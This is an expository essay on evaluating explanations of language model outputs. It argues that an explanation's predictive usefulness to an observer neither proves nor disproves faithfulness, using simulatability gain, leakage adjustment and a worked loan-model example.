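# Why predictive usefulness of an explanation neither establishes nor rules out faithfulness

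## Explanations, observers and the two standards

A large language model reaches an answer through billions of arithmetic operations, and people can seldom work out the reasons for the answer by examining those operations. They rely instead on explanations, which are short accounts, mostly in ordinary language, of why the model gave an answer. Researchers judge these explanations by two standards. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, and it is predictively useful if it helps someone predict what the model will say.

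Experimenters can count correct predictions, whereas they cannot watch a model reason. Many of them therefore measure predictive usefulness and draw conclusions about faithfulness. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the usual reason: the model's computation is not directly observable, so they study its behaviour. How far that inference holds depends on the kind of explanation, on what the predictor already knows and on what the predictor has to predict. Call the model under explanation the target model, and the person or program that tries to predict its answers the observer. (Papers also write "simulator", "predictor" or "judge".)

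### One answer, explained three ways

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three open-weight language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. One question asks who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. A sentence in the passage mentions the British engineer Arthur Woolf, who invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. The target model answers "Arthur Woolf".

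A chain-of-thought rationale is reasoning the model writes before it answers. For the Woolf question, the model wrote that, according to the passage, Woolf patented the engine "in 1805, not 1804", and then gave his name as the answer. A post-hoc rationale is a justification the model writes after it answers. In that version, the model gave Woolf's name first, then wrote that the text has him patenting the engine in 1805, "directly linking him to the patent".

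The order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each from everything before it. Reasoning can therefore shape the answer only if it comes first. For this reason, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that chain-of-thought rationales would reveal the decision process more often than post-hoc ones, but in their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they did not do substantially better. Even reasoning that comes first may not have shaped the answer, since the model may have been going to answer "Arthur Woolf" whatever it wrote beforehand.

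A feature attribution comes from a separate procedure, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Hong and Roth used MExGen, a method from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) that needs only the target model's outputs. It alters parts of the input, runs the model again and gives a part a high score if altering it changes the output a lot. MExGen first scored whole sentences of the passage, then scored the words inside the top sentence. The top sentence was the one about Woolf's method and patent, and the top word was "Arthur". To make these scores comparable with the rationales, Hong and Roth put them into fixed templates, such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence" followed by the sentence.

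Both rationales are about the passage, and anyone who has the passage can confirm that they describe it accurately. Neither mentions the model, but readers take them for accounts of the model because it wrote them when asked to reason or explain. The attribution text is explicitly about the model, and whether it is true depends on what happens to the answer when the sentence changes. An explanation can therefore be true of the passage but false of the model, and only its truth about the model bears on faithfulness.

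### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people.

To illustrate the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it.

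An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong, as long as it describes how the model made the mistake. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also prefer to grade faithfulness on a scale rather than give yes-or-no verdicts, because an explanation simplifies the model's computation and there will always be inputs on which the two differ. They find it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular neighbourhood of inputs.

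There is less agreement on what counts as the model's "reasoning process", and they found no standard formal definition in the literature. For a single answer, we can still ask fairly concrete questions, such as whether the model used the date in the question about Woolf or picked the name nearest to the word "patented". If it ignored the date, its remark about 1805 and 1804 is plausible and correct about the passage, but unfaithful.

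### The prediction test

To test whether the model used the date, someone could change the date and see whether the output changes. The prediction test is similar, but it adds an observer who uses the explanation to predict the output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two simulation tasks for human participants. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In the original form of counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the input, output and explanation and says what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead had the experimenter change the input and the observer predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. Later work on language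 models has kept this version.

In forward simulation, an observer can sometimes predict the model's answer without learning anything about the model. For example, an observer who reads that Arthur Woolf patented the engine in 1805 can copy his name when asked how the model will answer the question of who patented the engine in 1805. Hase and Bansal saw the same problem in explanations that include the model's predicted probability, so they kept the explained examples separate from the test items even in the test they called forward simulation.

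Counterfactual simulation is a more demanding test, in which an observer uses a model's explanation to predict its answers to other questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, so an observer will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In another of their examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it did not. The explanation led to the wrong prediction even though it was sensible and factually accurate. Across Chen and colleagues' data, how plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it supported such predictions.

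In full, the test runs as follows, with a follow-up invented for the Woolf case.

1. The target model answers the original question, and the experimenter obtains an explanation of that answer from the model or from an attribution method.
2. The target model also answers a related question, say, who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1804. The observer does not see this answer.
3. The observer sees the original question, the target model's answer to it and the related question, and predicts how the target model answered the related question.
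4. The observer predicts again with the same material plus the explanation.
5. The experimenter checks both predictions against what the target model actually said.

An observer with no explanation might predict that the model will answer "Arthur Woolf" again. An observer who has read the chain-of-thought rationale may infer that the model distinguishes 1805 from 1804, and predict that it will call the new question unanswerable. The explanation has helped if the model does so, and has misled the observer if the model repeats "Arthur Woolf". Predictions are scored against the model's answer, not the correct one, so an observer who knows the history of steam engines gets no credit for giving the correct answer when the model is wrong.

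Hong and Roth ran 1,204 such pairs of questions, with GPT-5-mini as the main observer. They counted exact matches between predicted and actual answers and scored partial overlap in wording. In the prompts they print, the observer sees the two questions, the answer and, in the second round, the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the observer new information, whether or not it reveals anything about the model.

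Research groups differ in what they count as a counterfactual. Hong and Roth drew another question at random from the same passage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used real records, such as descriptions of patients, that differ from the original in at most two features. If two patients differ only in age and the model changes its diagnosis, age mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added a hint to the original question, such as that a Stanford professor favours one of the options, and used the question without the hint as the counterfactual.

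The distance between the two inputs affects what the test measures. Mayne and colleagues borrow a case in which a model says that a hummingbird outweighs a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what the model believes about dollar bills, and an honest explanation of the first answer would not include that.

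The observers who make the predictions also vary. Hase and Bansal tested trained undergraduates. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models. Most recent experiments prompt a language model to act as the observer, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one observer model with explanations and another without them, then compares the two.

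### From predictions to a score

An observer's accuracy with the explanation means little by itself. Chen and colleagues reported that predictions from explanations matched the model about 80% of the time on two-way questions, but they had no round without explanations, so the figure cannot show how much the explanations contributed. An observer who simply assumed that the model usually answers correctly might have come close. The standard measure subtracts that starting point:

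Predictive gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Researchers call this quantity simulatability gain. It is a net figure, so improvements and harms can cancel out. Hase and Potts score each case separately, calling an explanation "actively helpful" if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one and "actively harmful" if it does the reverse. In Hong and Roth's exact-match counts for one target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, post-hoc rationales corrected 90 of the 1,204 predictions and made 51 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 39 predictions, or 3.2 percentage points.

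The gain also depends on how much room the observer had to improve. An observer who is right 95% of the time unaided cannot gain more than five points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the observer predicts every answer correctly once it has the explanations. A value of 0 means the explanations do not change its accuracy, and a negative value means they lower it.

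If an observer is right in 70% of cases without explanations and in 80% with them, the predictive gain is 10 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 30 points, so the normalized gain is 10/30, or 33%, which means the explanations removed a third of the errors. With a starting accuracy of 50%, the same 10 points would give a normalized gain of only 20%. The measure becomes unstable when starting accuracy is high. At 95%, a gain of one point gives a normalized gain of 20%, and Mayne and colleagues warn that the variance grows as the denominator shrinks.

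A normalized gain of 1 may be impossible if the target model answers inconsistently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that if a model answers A to a question in only 60% of its attempts, no observer can predict its answer to that question more than 60% of the time. If the ceiling on overall accuracy in the worked case were 90%, the highest possible normalized gain would be 67%, and the observer's 33% would be half of that.

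None of this arithmetic involves the process inside the target model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, therefore treat the test as a measure of how useful an explanation is to an observer, not of faithfulness. But Mayne and colleagues describe a normalized gain of 1 as "perfectly faithful", and Hase and Potts label a chain of thought faithful whenever the observer who reads it predicts correctly.

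The choice of reading matters because the results differ. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved predictions for all the models they tested, whereas in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) the explanations of two untrained Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of five observers. The latter paper suggests that the different tasks may explain the contrast. If a predictive gain were the same thing as faithfulness, we would have to conclude that models explain themselves faithfully in one set of tasks and not in the other.

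Suppose rationales like the one about Woolf raise an observer's accuracy in predicting the model's answers from 70% to 80%. This gain would not establish faithfulness, because the rationales could have helped by passing on facts from the passage while the model picked its names without looking at the dates. If accuracy had stayed at 70%, that would not rule out faithfulness either. The model might still have checked each date exactly as it described, and the follow-up questions might have depended on something else.

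## Why neither property implies the other

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on two things, the target model and the explanation itself. Its predictive gain depends on both of these and also on who makes the predictions and what they have to predict. Written as functions:

Faithfulness = F(target model, explanation)

Predictive gain = G(target model, explanation, observer, questions)

An experimenter can therefore change the gain by swapping the observer, which leaves the target model, the explanation and its faithfulness unchanged. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the gain from Llama-3's chain-of-thought rationales fell from 24.0 points to 17.9. Of the four language models that Poché and colleagues tried as observers, three predicted slightly better with explanations and one, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted worse. Lewis-Lim and colleagues avoided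 stronger models as observers because these predict so well without a rationale that adding one improves their predictions less.

A simple invented case shows that neither property implies the other. Variation in the gain between observers is not enough to prove this, because the gain could vary and still be positive for every true explanation and for no false one.

### A loan model that goes by postcode

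Suppose a bank uses a model that approves loan applicants whose postcode is on a list, refuses everyone else and ignores the rest of the form. Out of 100 applicants, the model approves 60. People in the listed postcodes tend to earn more, so a rule that approved everyone with an income above £30,000 would make the same decision as the model for 95 of the 100.

An observer has to predict all 100 decisions. The forms show income, age, occupation and so on, but the bank has blanked out the postcodes. Without an explanation, the observer does not know which entry matters, guesses "approve" every time and scores 60%. (In most experiments the observer also sees one of the model's earlier answers. Leaving that out keeps the arithmetic simple.)

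Now someone tells the observer that the model bases its decisions on income and approves anyone who earns more than £30,000. The observer applies this rule and scores 95%. The predictive gain is 35 points, and the normalized gain is 35/40, or 87.5%. Yet the explanation is false, because the model never uses income.

Another observer gets the same forms and is truthfully told that the model decides by postcode, along with the model's list of postcodes. This observer cannot see the postcode for any of the forms and so cannot use the list. The score stays at 60%, which means the true explanation has a gain of zero. This assumes the observer does not realise that the listed postcodes are the richer ones, since income could then stand in for postcode.

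If the bank puts the postcodes back on the forms, the observer with the list gets all 100 decisions right, a gain of 40 points. The observer who believes the income explanation still gets 95, so the true explanation now does better, but only by five points. A researcher who tested the income explanation alone would see the same large gain as before. The observer needs the list as well as the postcodes, because someone who knew only that the model "goes by postcode" could not tell which ones it favours and would still be guessing.

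The questions can also change. If every listed postcode in the 100 files is swapped for an unlisted one, and vice versa, while incomes stay the same, the model reverses every decision. It now approves 40 applicants and refuses 60, so an observer who always guesses "approve" scores 40%. The observer with the list still scores 100%. The observer who goes by income makes the same predictions as before but now scores 5%, because those predictions are wrong in the 95 files where income and postcode used to agree.

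| Test | No explanation | "It goes by income" (false) | "It goes by postcode", with the list (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files, postcodes hidden | 60% | 95% (gain +35) | 60% (gain 0) |
| Original files, postcodes shown | 60% | 95% (gain +35) | 100% (gain +40) |
| Postcodes switched, incomes unchanged | 40% | 5% (gain −35) | 100% (gain +60) |

In every row, the income explanation is false and the postcode explanation is true. An explanation's usefulness also depends on what the observer already believed. Someone who already assumed that banks lend by income would have scored 95% on the original files without the income explanation, so it would have added nothing.

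The income explanation succeeds on the original files because income and postcode are correlated. *How do I fool you?* (2019) contains a formal version of this point. There the explanation is a simple model, and its fidelity is how closely its predictions match the outputs of the black box it explains. Users want the black box to use some input features and would prohibit others. According to the paper's theorem, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading, because it looks acceptable when the prohibited features do not appear in it. Intuitively, this happens when the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones. If income had matched postcode in all 100 files, the income explanation would have scored 100%, and users who object to lending by postcode would have had no warning.

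A false explanation can be useful even without a correlation of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map, which marks the words that supposedly mattered most to a model. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so do better at their own task, although the highlights are unrelated to what the model relied on. Their example concerns users' decisions, but such a heat map would also help an observer who knows the right answers to predict the model's answers. The observer could predict the right answer when content words are highlighted and a wrong one when punctuation is highlighted.

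### Defining faithfulness by prediction

Some researchers would dispute that the two properties are separate, because they define or measure faithfulness through prediction. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work usually tested faithfulness by training a program to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. They call simulatability, which is the same test with a person in place of the program, "a special case of faithfulness". By this definition, an explanation can be faithful without being simulatable (their example is a model's raw weights), but any explanation that lets people predict the model is faithful. The income explanation would therefore count as largely faithful on the original files.

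By contrast, Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They have good reasons for basing a measure on it. People want explanations largely to predict how a model will treat the next case. LIME and SHAP, two standard attribution methods, already work on this basis, since they fit a simple model to a complicated one and judge the fit by prediction. Many alternative tests of faithfulness, which plant a misleading hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it, are also becoming less informative as newer models stop following the hints.

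Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) give a more careful version of the principle in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark that scores explanation methods by how well they help GPT-4 predict a smaller model's yes-or-no answers. They separate faithfulness from completeness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. They argue that a totally faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate prediction on new inputs. Predictive success is therefore necessary for having both faithfulness and completeness.

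This is right, provided that the observer can see the relevant inputs and knows how to apply the explanation. But it has limited use when prediction fails, because the explanation may have been false, true but incomplete, or too hard for the observer. Averaged across topics, none of the four explanation methods that Mills and colleagues tested beat the control without explanations. They had checked that GPT-4 predicted better when given explanations known to be correct, so an incapable observer is unlikely to be the only reason. The explanations could still have been false or incomplete. For example, "it goes by postcode" without the list is incomplete and would have failed in the same way.

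Incompleteness also complicates tests in which experimenters plant a hint in the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a rationale can be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out the hint. The omission may mean that the rationale is false, or only that it is a summary.

Even if predictive usefulness is necessary for faithfulness, it is not sufficient. Mills and colleagues illustrate this with a method that "explains" a model's answers to calculus questions by writing lessons on calculus. If the model usually gets calculus right, these lessons could help an observer predict its answers, although the method uses no information about the model's internals. To reduce this problem, they chose questions with no objectively correct answer and tested the observer on scenarios with details missing from the examples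 it had seen.

Part of this dispute is verbal, and researchers can settle that part by agreeing on terms. If "faithful" means "helps observers predict", then a gain in prediction establishes faithfulness. But the income explanation would then be 87.5% faithful on the original files and −58% faithful once the postcodes switch, and we would need another word for whether the model uses income. Poché and colleagues avoid this by calling the predictive benefit usefulness, but some work mixes the two terms. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* repeats the "special case" wording from Chen and colleagues and then uses simulatability to measure usefulness.

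Researchers cannot settle by agreement whether an experiment's gain in prediction is good evidence about the model's process, because that depends on whether a false explanation would have produced the same gain. Mayne and colleagues write that better prediction "alone does not confirm" that explanations contain the true decision criteria, so they also tested explanations written by other models.

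They also say that the validity of their measure depends on which counterfactuals the experimenter picks. They chose real records because artificial edits can produce incoherent cases, such as patients with medically inconsistent details. In the loan example, though, real records would contain few of the pairs that could reveal the income explanation as unfaithful. These are pairs of applicants who have the same income but get different decisions. Income must predict the wrong decision for at least one applicant in each pair, and it does so in only five files in 100.

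The choice of definition also affects how we read published results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues (October 2026) measure faithfulness by normalized gain. They trained three reasoning models to write shorter chains of thought, using three training methods and several length limits. Normalized gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 resulting settings, and they report that training mostly reduces faithfulness.

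But they trace most of the loss to models that answer less consistently, which lowers the best score any observer can reach. The clearest case is Olmo3-7B on a diabetes diagnosis task. Before the training, it answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its rationales. After one version of the training, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its rationales. The normalized gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

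The rationales did become somewhat less faithful, since a rationale that treats glucose as decisive overstates its role in a model that follows it only loosely. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues acknowledge that such rationales may still correctly name the factor the model relies on most, so a drop of 65 points is a poor measure of how much less accurate they became. A rise in the score has the same problem. On a bank marketing task, the normalized gain for Qwen3-4B rose by around 20 points under one training method, while the model's consistency rose from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%. The model had become easier to predict, which can happen without its rationales becoming more accurate.

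### Would predicting every possible input be enough?

In the loan example, switching the postcodes showed that the explanation was false. One might reply that the only problem was a narrow set of test files, and that an explanation that led to correct predictions on every possible input would have to be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on an assumption of this kind, which they call the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They group forward simulation and fidelity under this assumption and leave open whether it is true.

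Leaving randomness aside, it is fairly safe to assume that two models that run the same process will make the same predictions, but matching predictions don't show that two models run the same process. One program can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and divides by 2. Both return 5,050, and they also agree when the sum ends at any other positive whole number. Someone who believes that the second program adds the numbers one at a time will predict all of its outputs correctly but be wrong about how it works.

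*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) provides a real case in neural networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 when there are 12 hours. Some networks use the Clock algorithm, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle and finds the answer from the midpoint's position. Which algorithm appears depends on details such as the network's width, and networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

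With 12 hours there are only 144 pairs of numbers, so an observer could check every possible input. If both networks had learned the task perfectly, anyone who can add on a clock face could predict all 144 answers from either network without learning which algorithm it used.

The Model Assumption would also lead us to reject good explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to derive the rule that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly distinguished a Clock network from a Pizza network would break this rule.

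The example is open to challenge, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. This algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Roughly, each cluster of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced candidate answers, and adding the clusters' outputs singles out the candidate they share. On this view, the two networks use the same process at one level of description and different processes at a lower one.

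A claim about a model's process can be assessed only at a specified level of description. This does not justify the Model Assumption, though. To support the claim of a shared algorithm, the paper examines which answers individual neurons and clusters favour in each kind of network. Matching outputs would not have been enough, because the two programs that sum to 5,050 also produce the same output.

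The objection is partly right. Whether changing the postcode can change the decision is a fact about the model's inputs and outputs, so an observer who could predict every output, including those for all the switched files, would know the answer. Perfect prediction would show which parts of the input affect the output, but not the steps in between. A feature attribution is mostly a claim about these effects, whereas a chain-of-thought rationale, read as an account of the model, is also a claim about the steps. Perfect prediction would therefore confirm more of an attribution than of a rationale.

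In practice, nobody can test every input. A scenario in *ALMANACS* has five blanks with 15 possible phrases for each, which makes 759,375 versions, and the benchmark tests 50 of them. A passage of ordinary text has far more variants.

### Explanations mean different things to different readers

One could also dispute the claim that faithfulness does not depend on the observer. An explanation has to mean something before it can be true or false, and readers disagree about what explanations mean. If the meaning depends on the reader, perhaps faithfulness does too.

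Chen and colleagues found that human observers disagreed about what a model's explanation implied for other questions. In one example, a model answered that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. The observers then considered whether they could infer the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some thought they could, because the explanation showed that the model answers such questions by comparing lifespans. Others thought they could not, because the explanation did not mention the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Across the yes-or-no questions, agreement between observers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was about 0.27 on a task about which of two replies people would prefer.

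So the same two sentences can be read as a general claim about the model's method or as a pair of facts about monkeys and humans. The general claim is true if the model does compare lifespans, whereas the pair of facts is not about the model. The objection is therefore partly correct, because an explanation is faithful or unfaithful only under some reading.

Readers can agree on how to interpret an explanation, and Chen and colleagues wrote a rule for doing so. Observers ask whether the explanation logically entails an answer to the new question, using common sense where necessary. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so observers should make no prediction from it.

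Once everyone reads an explanation the same way, whether it is true depends only on the model, but the predictive gain also depends on what observers can see. Observers of the loan model who all understand "it goes by postcode" in the same sense and have the same list will gain 40 points if they can see the postcodes and nothing if they cannot.

Even when its meaning is clear, a true explanation can lead to a wrong prediction if the observer does not know what else the model believes, as with the pea and the dollar bill. A model that does not class pigs as omnivores could follow its stated rule that omnivores can use chopsticks and still answer that pigs cannot. Chen and colleagues told observers to fill such gaps with human knowledge, so observers would predict that the model says pigs can. Their mistake would count against the explanation even though the model had followed it.

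## Correct predictions from leaked answers and prior knowledge

Observers who fill the gaps in an explanation with general knowledge are often right. They are also right when the explanation happens to contain the answer they have to predict. They don't need to learn anything about how the target model works in either case, but their predictions count the same as any other correct prediction.

### Explanations that give the answer away

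*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a question about a man who buys a new water hose and then finds his old one near his car. The target model had to choose whether he found it in a garden shed, a hardware store or a garage. It chose the garage and explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This claim is false and doesn't describe the model, but it reveals which option the model picked. The observer, also a program, predicted the model's answer incorrectly from the question alone and correctly once it had the explanation, so by the ordinary measure the explanation helped.

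Answer leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the answer that the observer has to predict. In 2020, researchers mostly judged machine-written explanations by how closely their wording matched human-written ones. Hase and colleagues objected that this measures plausibility. They proposed measuring predictive gain instead, with a correction for leakage.

The correction starts from a causal diagram with three influences on whether the observer predicts correctly. The question alone may be enough for a correct prediction, the content of the explanation may inform the observer, and the explanation may leak the answer. Hase and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the content. The predictive gain already removes the effect of the question. To control for leakage, they separated the items whose explanations leak the answer from the rest and measured the gain in each group.

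That requires some way of telling which items leak. They showed the observer the explanation without the question, and if it could still predict the model's answer, they classed the item as leaking. They then gave the two groups equal weight, however many items each contained:

Adjusted score = (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items) / 2

Suppose a test has 100 items, and on 80 of them the explanation leaks the answer, so the observer can read it off. Explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points on the leaking items, which adds 24 correct predictions, and lower it by 10 points on the other 20, which removes two. The raw gain is 22 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (30 − 10)/2 = 10. The drop on the non-leaking items barely affects the raw gain because leaking items outnumber them four to one.

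The adjusted score still gives half its weight to the leaking items. If all 30 points there came from copying, even a score of 10 is too high. One could discard the leaking items, but Hase and colleagues did not regard leakage as a fault, because good explanations usually leak. It is hard to explain why the answer is "garage" without mentioning garages. By their test, human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions like the one about the hose, and about 97% of the time on SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

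Their main results come from older target models, which had about 220 million parameters and learned to explain themselves by imitating human explanations. Even so, the results show how much the adjustment can matter. One model answered the commonsense questions and then wrote a justification for each answer. With these justifications, the observer predicted 92.3% of the model's answers, compared with 90.1% of human answers when given human explanations. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which was within the margin of error of zero. Another model wrote an explanation for every option before choosing one. The observer predicted fewer of its answers, 88.5%, but its explanations had an adjusted score of 10.3.

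These scores were not very stable. When Hase and colleagues retrained the model that had scored −1.3, starting from two other random seeds, it scored 0.3 and 6.3. Replacing the observer with a different language model changed the score of the human explanations on SNLI from 4.3 to −1.1.

The test for leakage also missed many cases. Three authors took the observer's role on 600 items, and they could predict the answer from the explanation alone for 87 (about 41%) of the 214 items that the program had classed as non-leaking. The test can also class non-leaking items as leaking, because an observer that picks one of three options at random will be right a third of the time, and each lucky guess puts an item in the leaking group.

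Leaked answers may raise readers' ratings of explanations, just as they raise the raw score. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the program could get the answer from the explanation alone.

### When nearly every explanation leaks

The adjustment depends on having enough non-leaking items. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) reports a criticism it credits to *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). If every explanation leaks, the adjusted score is undefined because one of the two groups is empty. If all but one leak, the score can be high even though the explanations are trivial.

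Suppose that 99 of 100 explanations merely state the answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 40 points. The remaining explanation accounts for half the adjusted score. If it doesn't change the observer's prediction, the score is 20. If it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the score is 70, and if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, the score is −30.

Explanations can leak a lot about the answer without stating it. Sia and colleagues note that on SNLI an explanation's wording is often enough to reveal the answer, because people who explain a contradiction tend to write that one thing "is not" another. They also tested a version of the task in which the model compares a sentence with a picture. They trained a program to write explanations from the sentence, the picture and the model's answer, and then tried giving it only the answer. Explanations written from the answer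 alone cannot describe what in the sentence or picture led to it, yet they got a higher adjusted score (0.068) than those written from all three (0.047).

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found the same fault on yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning. They compared human rationales with empty ones that turn the question and its answer into a statement. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale is that he is a person and that people can ride horses, while the empty one is just that he could ride a horse. The human rationales had an adjusted score of 0.024 and the empty ones 0.131. The score was undefined for rationales that said only "The answer is True" or its opposite, because all of them leaked the answer. On a multiple-choice dataset, where the adjusted score could be calculated for every type, the rationales that only stated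 the answer scored highest.

They correct for this by training an observer to ignore leaks. A small program first learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. Because it is too simple to reason, the words it relies on are probably the ones that leak the answer. A second program rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and the observer trains on all the versions, so it learns to ignore whatever changes between them. With this observer, the human rationales scored 0.115 on the yes-or-no questions and the empty restatements scored 0.043. Adding "The answer is True" or "False" to the human rationales barely changed their score.

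This solves much of the leakage problem, but the resulting score does not measure faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues scored rationales by how well they support the correct answer in the dataset, without using a target model. The fact that people can ride horses helps answer the question whether or not any model considered it. *FRAME* (2022) argues that treating tests that do use a model's own answers as tests of faithfulness also requires fairly strong assumptions, and that the most predictive rationale may not cover all of the model's reasoning.

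Pruthi and colleagues instead withheld explanations during the test. They compare this to learning to predict a university's admissions decisions by studying past applications, each with the committee's decision and reasons, and then being tested on new applications without reasons. In their experiments, the observer was usually a program. One copy trained on the target model's answers and explanations, another trained on the answers alone, and both then predicted answers to new items.

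The observer cannot copy the answer from the explanation, because it does not have the explanation when it makes its prediction. The design also keeps an explanation from helping the observer by encoding the answer. For example, an explanation method could highlight the first word of a review when the model's verdict is negative and the second word when it is positive. An observer trained on these highlights could use them to predict every verdict, but they would teach it nothing it could apply to a review without highlights.

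Counterfactual simulation removes the simplest kind of leakage in a different way. The observer sees the original answer in both rounds, so an explanation that only repeats it adds no information. But the explanation can contain the answer to the new question. If the new question were what Arthur Woolf invented in 1804, an observer without the passage could copy the answer from any explanation that quoted the sentence about his method and his engine, even an attribution that had wrongly ranked that sentence first.

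### Observers who already know the task

Observers can still use what they already know when explanations are withheld at test time. Pruthi and colleagues also tested their design on 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 film reviews with a model's verdicts and highlighted words, then predicted its verdicts on 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had seen highlights from two standard attribution methods were right 68% and 69% of the time, and those who had seen random highlights were right 75% of the time, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that people find it hard to learn a model's behavior from a few examples and that their preconceptions interfere.

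Language models have preconceptions too, and they are good at the tasks researchers usually choose for these tests. Poché and colleagues (September 2026) examined how much this affects the results. Their target models were text classifiers that sorted news stories by topic, film reviews by sentiment, short texts by emotion and biographies by occupation. The observers were four language models.

The test protocol was the same for attributions, rationales and concept explanations. Concept explanations identify patterns in the classifier's internal activity and describe each with a few words, such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" for a pattern that supports the class "dentist". The classifiers could not generate text, so a separate language model wrote the rationales. These results therefore do not directly concern models that explain themselves.

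In the fullest version of the test, an observer read a description of the task, 20 example texts with the classifier's decisions, and explanations. It then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts without explanations. In the barest version, it got only the task description and the names of the classes. Poché and colleagues chose texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. An observer that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5.

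Observers given only the class names, and none of the classifier's decisions, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If the classifier got 50 of 100 texts right, an observer scoring 0.7 must match it on 70. Even an observer that matches all 50 correct answers must then match 20 of the 50 wrong ones, so it shares at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. One likely reason for the shared mistakes is that the same texts mislead both. For example, any model that sorts biographies may mistake a surgeon's for a physician's.

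Explanations added little to the observers' scores. For the three observers that benefited, concept explanations typically raised the score by one to three points. Attributions gave a statistically significant gain with only one observer, and rationales with none. Poché and colleagues suggest that the observers mostly solve the task themselves and that explanations change their predictions only slightly. They call this the shortcut hypothesis and give several pieces of evidence for it.

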